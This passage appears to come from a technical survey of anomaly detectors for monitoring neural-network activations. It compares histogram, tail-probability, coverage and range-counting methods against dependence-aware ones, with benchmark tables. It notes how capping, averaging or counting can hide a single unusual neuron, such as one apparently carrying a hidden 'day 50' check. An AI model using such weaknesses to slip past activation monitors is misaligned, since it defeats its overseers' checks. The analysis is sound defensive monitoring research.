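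Equal-count bins work better than fixed-width bins when the data has large gaps. If one value is 1,000 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, ten fixed-width bins put everything but the outlier in the first bin. Goldstein and Dengel therefore recommend equal-count bins for unknown or long-tailed distributions. They mention the square root of N, the number of data points, as a common choice for k, the number of bins.

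HBOS then rescales each histogram so that its tallest bar has height 1, and adds up the logarithms of the inverse heights:

HBOS(x) = log(1/h₁(x₁)) + log(1/h₂(x₂)) + … + log(1/h_d(x_d)).

This is the sum of marginal scores under the independence assumption, plus a constant. Goldstein and Dengel say that the rescaling gives every feature equal weight, but it adds the same amount to every input's score, so it cannot change the ranking. The neuron in the first section had bins with densities of 1.2 and 0.02. If 1.2 is the tallest bar, rescaling changes their scores from −0.3 and 5.6 bits to 0 and 5.9 bits, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

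Goldstein and Dengel scored the same data that they used to build the histograms, so no value fell in an empty bin. A monitor scores new inputs, which can fall in empty bins and get an infinite score. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Unsupervised Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) describes a version of HBOS with a regularising constant and a tolerance for values outside the bins. Such a constant can hide anomalies. If a program adds 0.1 to every height, no neuron can contribute more than 3.3 bits, however strange its activation. Across normal inputs, the score of a single Gaussian neuron has a standard deviation of about 1 bit, and the sum over 4,096 independent ones has a standard deviation of about 65 bits. The contribution of one very unusual neuron, such as the one carrying the "day 50" check in Xu's example, would be indistinguishable from that variation.

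For N rows, the running time of HBOS is proportional to N with fixed-width bins and to N log N with equal-count bins, whereas a standard nearest-neighbour search takes time proportional to N². On a million rows with 15 features, HBOS took 38 seconds with one kind of bin and 46 with the other. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, took 23 hours and 46 minutes.

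Goldstein and Dengel compared the accuracy of HBOS and ten other detectors on three small datasets, using the best parameter settings for each. These are the AUROCs for HBOS, LOF and k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which scores a point by its distance to nearby data points.

| Dataset | HBOS | kNN | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Handwritten digits, global outliers | 0.921 | 0.989 | 0.886 |
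| Handwritten digits, local outliers | 0.765 | 0.985 | 0.988 |

A global outlier lies where the density is low overall. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (Bouman, 2023) defines a local outlier as a point where the density is low compared with nearby points. Goldstein and Dengel say the result in the last row is poor because histograms cannot model local outliers, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Even an exact density can miss a local outlier, since a point just outside a tight cluster may be in a denser region than a normal point in a loose one. Yet kNN, which does not adjust for local density either, reached 0.985. Because kNN measures distance in all the features at once, I expect much of the gap comes from the histograms' assumption that the features are independent.

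### Adding a histogram for every pair

Islam (2025), in *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)*, a preprint from the software company Okta, adds a two-dimensional histogram for each pair of features. If h_jk is the height of the cell that contains the input's values for features j and k, then

pair score(x) = the sum of −log h_jk(x_j, x_k) over all pairs with j < k.

EHBOS averages this with the HBOS score after normalising both, though Islam does not specify the normalisation.

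Islam illustrates the method with two synthetic datasets, each with two features and two outliers whose values on each feature are ordinary. In one, the normal points form two clusters and the outliers lie far from both. In the other, the normal points follow a straight line and the outliers lie well off it. HBOS gives all four outliers low scores, and the pair histogram gives them high ones. With two features, however, the pair histogram is the full joint histogram, so the examples don't show how well pairs work with many features. Islam plots the pair score alone for these examples, and suggests treating the choice between it and the average as a tunable setting. Someone running a monitor would usually have no labelled anomalies to tune it with.

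EHBOS had a higher AUROC than HBOS on ten of the 17 real datasets, a lower one on six and the same on one. The difference was less than 0.013 on nine datasets. The other eight are listed below.

| Dataset | Features | Anomalies | HBOS | EHBOS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 9 | 0.700 | 0.852 | +0.151 |
| Vowels | 12 | 50 | 0.681 | 0.740 | +0.059 |
| Cardio | 21 | 176 | 0.851 | 0.904 | +0.053 |
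| Vertebral | 6 | 30 | 0.310 | 0.359 | +0.050 |
| Satellite | 36 | 2,036 | 0.752 | 0.789 | +0.037 |
| Lympho | 18 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.856 | −0.144 |
| MNIST | 100 | 700 | 0.614 | 0.465 | −0.149 |
| Optdigits | 64 | 150 | 0.828 | 0.627 | −0.201 |

The average over all 17 fell slightly, from 0.785 to 0.779. Islam calls EHBOS competitive even where it does slightly worse, which is hard to square with the last three rows. The largest gain rests on nine anomalies, while two of the three large losses rest on 150 and 700. Those two datasets consist of images of handwritten digits, whose neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, so strong dependence was evidently not enough to make the pairs useful. On Vertebral, both detectors did worse than chance. (The preprint's text also gives 0.87 for Glass and 0.91 for Cardio, which does not match its own table.)

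Islam attributes the gains to feature interactions, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because going from single to pair histograms also changes the number of rows per cell. With ten bins per axis, the 214 rows of Glass average about 21 per bin in a single histogram and about two per cell in a pair histogram. If the number of bins per axis is the square root of the number of rows, a pair histogram averages one row per cell. Islam reports neither the number of bins nor any repeated runs, so the gains could come partly from finer cells and the losses partly from noisier ones.

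A shuffled control would separate the effect of dependence from the effect of sparse cells. The control shuffles each column of the reference data independently, which keeps every marginal distribution but destroys the dependence, then builds the pair histograms from the shuffled data with the same bins. *TaskBridge* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026) uses this kind of shuffling to create artificial anomalies and proves that it removes exactly the total correlation. With unlimited data, the shuffled pair score would rank inputs just as HBOS does on the same bins. On a real sample, any difference between HBOS and the shuffled pair score would therefore come from sparse cells, and any difference between the shuffled and unshuffled pair scores would come from dependence.

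### Why pair scores do not add up to a joint score

Let c_jk be the ratio of the true density of two features to the product of their marginals, like c(x) in the first section but for a single pair. Each of the d features belongs to d − 1 pairs, so

sum of pair scores = (d − 1) × (sum of marginal scores) − the sum of log c_jk over all pairs.

Even if the features are independent, the sum of the pair scores is d − 1 times the correct score. Dividing by d − 1 corrects that case, but it also divides every dependence term by d − 1. In the earlier example of two neurons that almost always match, a mixed pattern scored 6.6 bits more than a matching one under the joint density. With 4,096 neurons, dividing by 4,095 shrinks that difference to 0.0016 bits. An anomaly therefore has a noticeable effect only if it disturbs many pairs at once, for instance when one neuron stops matching thousands of others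 that it normally matches.

The pair sum can also count the same dependence many times. For the ten identical neurons in the first section, the exact score of the unusual state was 6.6 bits and the sum of marginals was 66. The 45 pairs score 6.6 bits each, for a total of 299 bits, which becomes 33 after dividing by nine. This is half the sum of marginals but still five times the exact score.

For some distributions, a formula that uses only pairs is correct. If the neurons form a chain like those in the previous section, the exact score is the sum of the marginal scores minus the sum of log c_jk over neighbouring pairs. A chain of 4,096 neurons has 4,095 such pairs, and including any others would count some of the dependence more than once.

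Other distributions have dependence that doesn't show up in any pair. Suppose three neurons are each on half the time, and the number that are on is always even. Any two of them are independent, so every pair histogram is flat. All three are never on together, yet that pattern gets the same pair score as the patterns that do occur.

### The cost for 4,096 activations

For an activation vector with 4,096 coordinates, the number of pairs is 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560.

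| | Single histograms | Pair histograms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of histograms | 4,096 | 8,386,560 |
| Cells, with 10 bins per axis | 40,960 | 838,656,000 |
| Memory, at 4 bytes per cell | 0.16 MB | 3.4 GB |
| Lookups to score one vector | 4,096 | 8,386,560 |

This is demanding but possible for one layer. For a model with 32 layers of this size, the tables would take up 107 GB. A language model also produces a new vector in each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Reference data is less of a problem, because about 10,000 inputs are enough for a ten-by-ten table, according to the error formula for joint histograms.

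Empty cells are a bigger problem. Even if a normal input had only a one-in-a-million chance of landing in an empty cell of any given table, it would land in about eight empty cells on average across all the tables. The score would then depend heavily on the value the engineer assigns to empty cells. Islam leaves high-dimensional data and the selection of useful pairs to future work. Another way to limit the resources needed is to build one-dimensional histograms along directions that combine many coordinates.

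### Tail probabilities in place of bins

Two popular detectors, *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), use tail probabilities, so they don't require a choice of bins. They compute the share of data points with a value at or below the new one, and the share at or above it. If 10 of 1,000 reference inputs have an activation at least as high as the new input's, the right tail probability is 0.01, which gives 6.6 bits.

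Both detectors compute three totals of these scores over the features. The first uses only left tails, the second uses only right tails, and the third uses, for each feature, the tail in the direction of its skew. The largest total is the anomaly score. In the ECOD experiments, a laptop could process a million rows with 10,000 features in two hours.

COPOD ("copula-based outlier detection") treats features as independent in its equations, although *EngineAD* (2026), a dataset of vehicle engine faults, describes it as using copulas to model dependencies between features. The derivation starts from the joint copula but then replaces it with a product of one-feature probabilities, which removes the dependence. The ECOD paper states the independence assumption explicitly and justifies it by the slow convergence of joint estimates in high dimensions. As published, the two scores are the same apart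 from notation, and their average AUROCs on 30 datasets, 0.825 and 0.824, agree to within rounding. Their software versions presumably differ a little, since later benchmarks report different results for them.

Tail probabilities miss some anomalies that a single histogram would catch. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 0 on about half the reference inputs and close to 1 on the rest. A value of 0.5 falls in an empty bin, but about half the reference values lie on each side of it, so ECOD and COPOD give it a score of only about 1 bit. The ECOD paper reports that ECOD performs poorly on two datasets, Ionosphere and Speech, in which the outliers are not in the tails of any feature.

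### Rankings on larger benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared 31 detectors on 790 datasets. They fitted each detector only to normal rows, as one would fit a monitor to a reference set. Their own method ranked first, with an average AUROC of 0.802, but they had no obvious stake in how the older detectors ranked. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tested many of the same detectors on 47 datasets from an older collection called ADBench.

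| Detector | Uses dependence | Average AUROC, 790 datasets | Average AUROC, 47 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | yes | 0.763 | 0.729 |
| LOF | yes | 0.742 | 0.658 |
| TabPFN density | yes | 0.736 | not tested |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | yes | 0.691 | not tested |
| Planar normalising flow | yes | 0.681 | not tested |
| ECOD | no | 0.681 | 0.744 |
| COPOD | no | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| HBOS | no | 0.666 | 0.743 |
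| Principal components (PCA) | yes | 0.645 | 0.741 |

On the 790 datasets, kNN scored almost 0.10 higher than HBOS. TabPFN, a model pretrained on many tables, also did well. It estimates the joint density by predicting each feature from the ones before it. But not all joint methods did well. The normalising flow only matched ECOD, and the detector based on principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, did worse than HBOS.

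The order reverses on the 47 datasets, where all three one-feature methods beat kNN and LOF, possibly because of the kinds of anomalies in ADBench. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), who assembled the 790 datasets in *MacrOData*, argue that ADBench mostly contains global outliers that resemble Gaussian noise and stand out in many features at once. A method can detect these without modelling dependence between features. How the methods were fitted may also matter. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* calls its baselines unsupervised, which normally means they were fitted to unlabelled data that includes the anomalies. In some ADBench datasets more than a third of the rows are anomalies, and anomalies that lie close together lower each other's kNN anomaly scores. Bouman compared 32 detectors on 52 datasets and likewise found that the best choice depended on the data, with kNN ahead on local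 anomalies and a variant of isolation forest, which isolates points by random splits, ahead on global ones.

Ding and colleagues also generated 800 synthetic datasets, some with "dependence outliers", which break the relations between features without necessarily having extreme values. These outliers would directly test how much assuming independence hurts detection, but the 14 detectors they ran do not include HBOS, ECOD or COPOD.

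These benchmarks show that detectors that ignore dependence can be useful on real data, and that detectors that use it can do worse. They don't establish which kind to use on activations, since the rankings differ even between collections of tables. Nearly half the ADBench datasets have fewer than 20 features, and the 790 newer ones have at most 1,024. An anomaly also has a good chance of showing up in a single column of a table, because people usually choose columns that are meaningful individually, while a single coordinate of a layer's output may not be.

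*TAD-Bench* (2025) comes closer to activations because it applies the same detectors to text embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent whole texts. On embeddings from a Qwen model, kNN scored higher than HBOS on four of seven datasets and lower on three. The largest difference favoured HBOS, which scored 0.69 against 0.21 for kNN. The anomalies in this benchmark are unusual texts, not ordinary texts that the model processes unusually.

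## Per-neuron histograms and ranges in classifiers

Two recent detectors use per-neuron statistics of a trained classifier's activations. NAC-UE builds a histogram for each neuron, while RangeAD records only each neuron's normal range. In their developers' tests, both beat several detectors that use dependence between variables. This doesn't show that dependence is unimportant, because the detectors also differ in which layers they use, how much they are tuned and whether they use activations at all.

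### Neuron activation coverage

Software engineers measure how much of a program their tests have run, since bugs are more likely to go unnoticed in untested code. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, apply this idea to neurons. They expect a network to be less reliable on a new image if it drives a neuron to a value that training images rarely produced.

Their detector, NAC-UE (the "UE" stands for uncertainty estimation), does not use the raw activation z_j of neuron j. It first computes a "state",

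state_j = sigmoid(α × z_j × ∂D/∂z_j).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's predicted probabilities. It is zero if the network gives every class the same probability, and grows as the network becomes more certain. The gradient ∂D/∂z_j is the rate at which D changes with the neuron's activation. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how steep the function is.

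The detector then divides this range into M bins and counts how many reference images put the neuron in each bin. The coverage of a bin with density p is

coverage = min(p, r) / r,

so every bin with a density of at least r gets full coverage. In practice, Liu and colleagues set r by choosing how many images it takes to fill a bin. For the last block of layers in their CIFAR-10 network they chose 50. A bin with 50 or 500 images then has a coverage of 1, a bin with 5 has 0.1, and an empty bin has 0. NAC-UE averages the coverage over the neurons in a layer and adds up the layers. A low total indicates an anomaly.

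A single neuron in an empty bin makes the sum of marginal scores infinite, but in NAC-UE it lowers the layer's average by only 1/N, which is 1/2,048 for the last block of a ResNet-50, a standard image network. The average is therefore robust to a few noisy neurons, but NAC-UE can only detect anomalies that put many neurons in unfamiliar states. The neuron carrying the "day 50" check in Xu's example would have almost no effect on the average.

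The method needs very little reference data, as expected of a marginal method. For the ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training images, an average of one for each of the network's 1,000 classes. Building the histograms for three blocks took about 8 seconds, compared with 1,088 seconds for ViM, a competing method. For a vision transformer, another type of image network, they used 50,000 images.

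### Results on image benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested NAC-UE on OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection. The normal images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) or ImageNet. For the CIFAR networks, the anomalies are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For the ImageNet networks, they are textures, photographs of plants and animals from other classes, and a varied collection called OpenImage-O.

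The table shows the average AUROC for NAC-UE and five methods that use dependence between neurons. The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariances between neurons, and the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a distance computed for all the classes together. ViM combines the network's output with the part of the activation vector that lies outside the main directions of variation.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
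|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAC-UE | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| Mahalanobis (MDS) | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.926 |
| Gram matrices | 0.717 | 0.734 | 0.797 | not tested |
| kNN | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 | 0.928 |

The Gram-matrix detector, which Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, is close to a range check on pairs of neurons. For each image, a Gram matrix lists the product of every two channels in a layer, summed over the positions in the image. The detector measures how far these sums fall outside the ranges seen in training. It detected one kind of anomaly very well and others badly. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it reached 0.956 on house numbers, ahead of NAC-UE's 0.924, but 0.464 on places, worse than chance. As with the pair histograms in EHBOS, adding pairwise information didn't reliably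 improve detection.

NAC-UE scored far higher than the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and on the ResNet-50, but its lead almost disappeared on the vision transformer, where the Mahalanobis distance was better on the plants and animals (0.960 against 0.937) and slightly better on OpenImage-O. The covariance model evidently suits some networks much better than others, so its low scores elsewhere are weak evidence against modelling dependence in general. ASH, which removes most of a layer's activations before computing the output, beat NAC-UE on the ResNet-50 with an average of 0.957, but fell to 0.516 on the vision transformer.

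The clearest exception on CIFAR-100 is photographs of places, where NAC-UE scored 0.731, compared with 0.794 for kNN and 0.834 for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 was 74%, compared with 61% for kNN. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's neurons behave less stably because it classifies only 77% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 95% for the CIFAR-10 network. This can't be the whole explanation, since kNN and the relative Mahalanobis distance used the same network.

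Much of NAC-UE's advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from using more layers. It combines four blocks of the ResNet, while OpenOOD's standard versions of kNN and the Mahalanobis distance use only the activations just before the output. With the last block alone, NAC-UE scored 0.932 on CIFAR-10, about the same as kNN, and 0.946 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, ahead of both kNN and ViM. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 0.584, far below kNN's 0.824 and also below the Mahalanobis distance. Adding the third block raised the score to 0.853. Extra layers don't help every method, since a version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers scored 0.660 on CIFAR-100, less than the single-layer version.

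### Anomalies close to the normal data

House numbers and textures look very different from the objects in CIFAR, so anomalies that resemble those objects more closely, called near-OOD, are a harder test. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as anomalies. NAC-UE averaged 0.909 and kNN 0.906, a gap about as large as the variation between the three trained networks. The relative Mahalanobis distance scored 0.898, the ordinary one 0.842 and the Gram matrices 0.587. NAC-UE had a clearer advantage in FPR95, at 31% against 34% for kNN.

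*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) repeats this test with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, which the appendix does not. kNN scored higher there, at 0.802 to NAC-UE's 0.759, but NAC-UE still had the higher average over near and far anomalies, at 0.834 to 0.817. Near anomalies may combine ordinary features in unusual ways, which would favour kNN, but that doesn't explain why kNN had no advantage on CIFAR-10.

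### Choosing the bins

Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins using the last block of the CIFAR-10 network.

| Bins (M) | Reference images per bin, on average | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.918 | 25.2% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.932 | 23.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.931 | 24.2% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.911 | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.897 | 40.4% |

Using too many bins causes the same problem as in a joint histogram, but much more mildly. Even with one reference image per bin, the detector still works fairly well, presumably because averaging over 512 neurons cancels some of the noise. The cap r also has only a moderate effect, as the AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.932 when r was varied from 0.1 to 50.

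The AUROC is much more sensitive to the steepness α. It was 0.855 with α = 1, 0.932 with α = 100 and 0.547 with α = 1,000. If the sigmoid is too flat, nearly all states fall in a few bins near the middle, and if it is too steep, they cluster at 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.001 to 3,000 across layers and networks.

They chose α, the number of bins and the count needed to fill a bin separately for each of four layers, so each network has twelve settings. They tuned these on validation sets that contained anomalies, which were 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for the CIFAR networks and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for the ImageNet networks. The test anomalies include different images from the same two sources. OpenOOD's rules allow this, but a method with twelve settings has more to gain from it than one with few. Someone monitoring for a previously unseen kind of anomaly would have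 to choose α without such examples.

### Why NAC-UE is not a clean test of independence

NAC-UE treats the neurons' states separately, but each state depends on the whole activation vector through the gradient. The derivative of D with respect to the network's output for class i (before the outputs become probabilities) is p_i − 1/C, where p_i is the predicted probability of the class and C is the number of classes. By the chain rule,

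∂D/∂z_j = the sum over classes i of (∂output_i/∂z_j) × (p_i − 1/C).

In the last block of a ResNet, ∂output_i/∂z_j is the weight w_ij from neuron j to class i, apart from a constant. If the network is almost certain of class c, p_c is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the sum is about w_cj minus the neuron's average weight over all classes. The state therefore measures how strongly the neuron supports the predicted class compared with an average class.

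Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, a weight of 0.3 to the predicted class and an average weight of 0 across classes. The product inside the sigmoid is 0.6α if the network is certain of its prediction and 0 if it gives every class the same probability. The activation is the same in both cases, but the state falls in a different bin because the other neurons changed the prediction. A histogram of the state can therefore detect some unusual combinations of activations that a histogram of the activation would miss.

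Liu and colleagues measured how much each ingredient contributes, using ImageNet as the normal data.

| Ingredients of the state | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.894 |
| Gradient of the outputs | 0.641 |
| Confidence (p_i − 1/C) | 0.810 |
| Activation and gradient of the outputs | 0.889 |
| Activation and confidence | 0.895 |
| Gradient of the outputs and confidence | 0.879 |
| All three | 0.946 |

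Of these results, the first row comes closest to testing the independence assumption. Histograms of a ResNet-50's raw activations reached 0.894, slightly below kNN (0.902), further below ViM (0.927), but well above the Mahalanobis distance (0.742). So assuming independence lowered the score only slightly relative to kNN, and NAC-UE's lead over kNN and ViM came entirely from adding the gradient and confidence. The test is not exact, because the histogram score is a capped average rather than a sum of log densities.

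### NAC-UE in later comparisons

The Mahalanobis scores that NAC-UE easily beat may understate what a covariance model can do. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) rescales every activation vector to length 1 before computing the distance. On ImageNet, this improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for every network tested. On average, it lowered the FPR95 by 7 percentage points relative to ViM, the best earlier method in that test, and it consistently beat kNN. These results don't show whether it would beat NAC-UE on the same networks, but the gap would probably be much smaller than in the original tables.

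Canevaro and colleagues called NAC-UE the best method on the CIFAR leaderboard that works on an already trained network. Their own detector scored higher on both CIFAR benchmarks, averaged over near and far anomalies. It feeds the network's activations into a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which passes each coordinate through its own learned curves. Training on a value changes a curve only near that value. The detector compares the trained curves with untrained copies and treats an input as an anomaly if most of the curves have barely changed at the values it produces.

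Because each curve in the first layer takes one coordinate as input, this detector also captures only marginal distributions. Canevaro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an L-shaped cloud of points. A point level with the top of the vertical arm and directly above the end of the horizontal arm lies far from the L, but each of its coordinates is ordinary, so the basic detector accepts it. They then split the training points into two clusters, roughly one for each arm, and train a detector on each. An input counts as normal if any detector accepts it, and both now reject this point.

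A monitor could split its reference set by predicted class or with a clustering algorithm and keep separate histograms for each group. This resembles the model of Vandermeulen and Ledent, in which coordinates are independent within each of k groups. It would capture the dependence that comes from differences between the groups, and each group's histograms would still need little data.

*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) adapted NAC to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. On six of ten datasets, its score correlated more strongly with the label "normal" or "anomalous" than the scores of two other methods did. One of these measured disagreement among ten trained networks, and the other, MC dropout, measured how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. However, the experimenters generated the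 anomalies by shifting the data by four standard deviations, and they tuned the method on anomalies of the same kind. A shift that large is easy to see one coordinate at a time, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method detects unusual combinations.

### HAct and histograms across neurons

*HAct* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2023) also uses activation histograms, but it builds them from a single image over all the connections in a layer, whereas NAC-UE builds them from a single neuron over many reference images. For each connection, HAct computes the absolute value of the incoming activation times the weight. It then makes one histogram of these values, ignoring those below a small cut-off because many activations are zero.

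For each class, HAct averages the histograms from training images. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between a new image's histogram and the average for the predicted class. This distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one histogram into the other. HAct raises an alarm if the distance is too large in any monitored layer.

Pooling discards information about which neuron produced each value. If two neurons have outgoing weights of the same sizes, an image that gives them activations of 2 and 0 produces the same histogram as one that gives them 0 and 2, even if only the first pattern occurs in training. If the weights differ in size, the histogram keeps some information about which neuron was active. HAct can detect a change in a layer's overall distribution of activity, but it does not estimate the joint or marginal densities of the activation vector.

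With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, HAct had a reported average FPR95 of 0.03%, compared with 20.7% for the best earlier method in the table, and an AUROC above 0.999. With a small network, and with eight CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the other two as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.671 using the last layer alone and 0.944 with a convolutional layer added.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi chose the cut-off by its performance on the same ImageNet anomalies they used for the final comparison. For a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, the FPR95 ranged from 0.08% to 28.6% depending on the cut-offs in two layers. Tuning can't fully explain the result on the ResNet-50, though, where any cut-off from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the convolutional layer gave 0.03%. That result could also come from an incidental difference between the image collections, such as how the files were compressed or resized. An error rate several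 hundred times lower than the previous best needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

### Counting neurons outside their ranges

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) simplifies the per-neuron histogram to two outcomes, inside and outside the normal range. The method runs a reference set through a trained network and records two quantiles of each neuron's activations as the limits of its range. With a cut of 1%, these are the 1st and 99th percentiles. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their ranges, regardless of how far outside they are.

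Hinkamp and colleagues first tested RangeAD on 12 tables from OddBench, a benchmark set from the MacrOData paper, which Klüttermann co-wrote. They chose tables with several normal classes, at least 30 features and a classification accuracy of at least 70%. For each table, they trained a three-layer classifier on the normal classes and monitored its first two layers before the ReLU step. With 100, 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, RangeAD had a higher average AUROC than all 18 competitors. Its weakest version scored 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best competitor, an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and it flags those it reconstructs badly.

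RangeAD was also the fastest, taking about 2 milliseconds for a test set, compared with 3.7 for the next fastest method. This excludes the time to run the classifier, which has to run anyway.

The competitors include HBOS, ECOD and COPOD, as well as kNN and other methods that use dependence between features. They ran as separate detectors, and their running times grew with the number of input features, which implies that they used only the raw inputs. The test therefore compares range counting on activations with other methods on raw data, and doesn't show whether ranges are better than kNN or a covariance model on the same activations.

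One of the paper's experiments suggests that the choice of space matters a great deal. RangeAD's AUROC was higher than that of almost all the competitors even before the classifier was trained, and training improved the results further. An untrained first layer computes random weighted sums of the features. RangeAD ignores dependence between neurons, but because each neuron mixes features, its range can detect broken relationships between features. For example, if two features are always equal in normal data, a neuron that computes their difference is always at 0 on that data, and any mismatch puts it outside its range.

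Hinkamp and colleagues tried between 10 and 3,000 neurons per layer. The AUROC rose steeply at first, peaked at 750 neurons and then declined slightly, although the classifier's accuracy kept improving. The gains may have levelled off because additional neurons increasingly repeat information from the others.

For images, they used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with 100,000 ImageNet test images as the reference set. The normal test images came from ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, and the anomalies were photographs of space and optical illusions involving animals. For sound, they trained a network on recordings of city noises and used gunshots as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for ranges inside the network's blocks, with two choices of cut. DeepSVDD trains a network to map normal data close to a single point.

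| Anomalies | RangeAD, 1% cut | RangeAD, 0.1% cut | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 0.989 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Space photographs | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Both | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.660 | 0.427 | 0.683 |
| Gunshots | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

The isolation forest did slightly better than the other methods on the optical illusions but no better than chance on the space photographs. The autoencoder did far worse than chance on the photographs, possibly because large dark areas are easy to reconstruct. Only RangeAD worked on both. Again, this is stronger evidence for using activations instead of raw pixels than for using ranges in particular. To save memory, Hinkamp and colleagues trained the autoencoder and DeepSVDD on only a tenth of the reference images in the image tests. The normal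 images were also probably unusually easy, since the transformer had likely seen many of them during training.

### Counting the same evidence many times

A count of neurons outside their ranges is easy to interpret only if the neurons are independent. With 1,000 neurons and a 1% cut at each end, each neuron is outside its range on 2% of normal inputs, so the average count is 20 whether or not the neurons are independent. But the spread around this average can vary greatly depending on how the neurons are related.

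If the neurons are independent, the count has a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the count reaches 40 would do so on about one in 23,000 normal inputs. If instead all 1,000 neurons are copies of one neuron, the count is always 0 or 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 2% of normal inputs.

The false alarm rate can be even higher between these extremes. If the neurons form 25 groups of 40 identical copies, the alarm sounds whenever at least one group is outside its range, which happens on 1 − 0.98²⁵, or 40%, of normal inputs.

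| 1,000 neurons | Average count | Standard deviation | Normal inputs with a count of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 4.4 | 0.004% |
| 25 groups of 40 copies | 20 | 28 | 40% |
| All copies of one neuron | 20 | 140 | 2% |

Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but weak dependence is enough to cause trouble. Let ρ be the average correlation between two neurons' being outside their ranges. For N neurons, each outside with probability q,

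variance of the count = N × q × (1 − q) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

With N = 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11 and raises the standard deviation from 4.4 to 14.7. A count of 40 is then only 1.4 standard deviations above the average.

Hinkamp and colleagues suggest a threshold on the share of neurons outside their ranges, such as 10%. The false alarm rate at this threshold depends on the dependence between neurons, which is unknown. Setting the threshold on held-out normal inputs avoids this problem whatever the dependence, because the number of out-of-range neurons on those inputs already reflects it, provided that later normal inputs resemble the held-out ones.

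But it doesn't restore the monitor's ability to find anomalies. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 neurons are copies of one neuron and the other 100 are independent. On 2% of normal inputs, the 900 copies leave their range together, so the threshold has to be 903 to keep false alarms below 1%. Now suppose an anomaly pushes 50 of the independent neurons outside their ranges. The probability of this on a normal input is below 10⁻⁵⁰, so the anomaly would have an extremely low joint density. But the count is usually only 50, so the monitor misses the anomaly 98% of the time.

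This failure does not show in the AUROC, which is about 0.98 because the anomaly has a higher count than about 98% of normal inputs. At the chosen threshold, the monitor catches only 2% of such anomalies. If the engineer accepted 5% false alarms, she could lower the threshold to 6 and catch all of these anomalies, but more than half of her false alarms would come from the harmless state of the 900 copies.

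NAC-UE's average has the same problem. The cap limits how much one neuron can contribute, but the average still counts 900 copies of that neuron 900 times. NAC-UE's gradient term may make the problem worse, because a drop in the network's confidence moves all the neurons' states towards the middle of the range at once.

Counting the copies as one neuron would fix the example, since the harmless state would then add 1 to the count and the anomaly would add 50. Doing that in a real layer requires information about which neurons vary together.

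## The Mahalanobis distance: means and pairwise covariances

A monitor can count 900 copies of one neuron as a single piece of evidence only if it accounts for how they vary together. The covariance matrix records this for every pair of neurons. The entry in row j and column k is the covariance of neurons j and k, which is the average over the reference set of (x_j − μ_j) × (x_k − μ_k), where x_j is the activation of neuron j and μ_j is its mean. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual neurons. The Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to measure how far a new activation vector lies from the mean of the reference set.

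### From the Gaussian density to a distance

A Gaussian distribution in d dimensions depends only on its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ. Its density is

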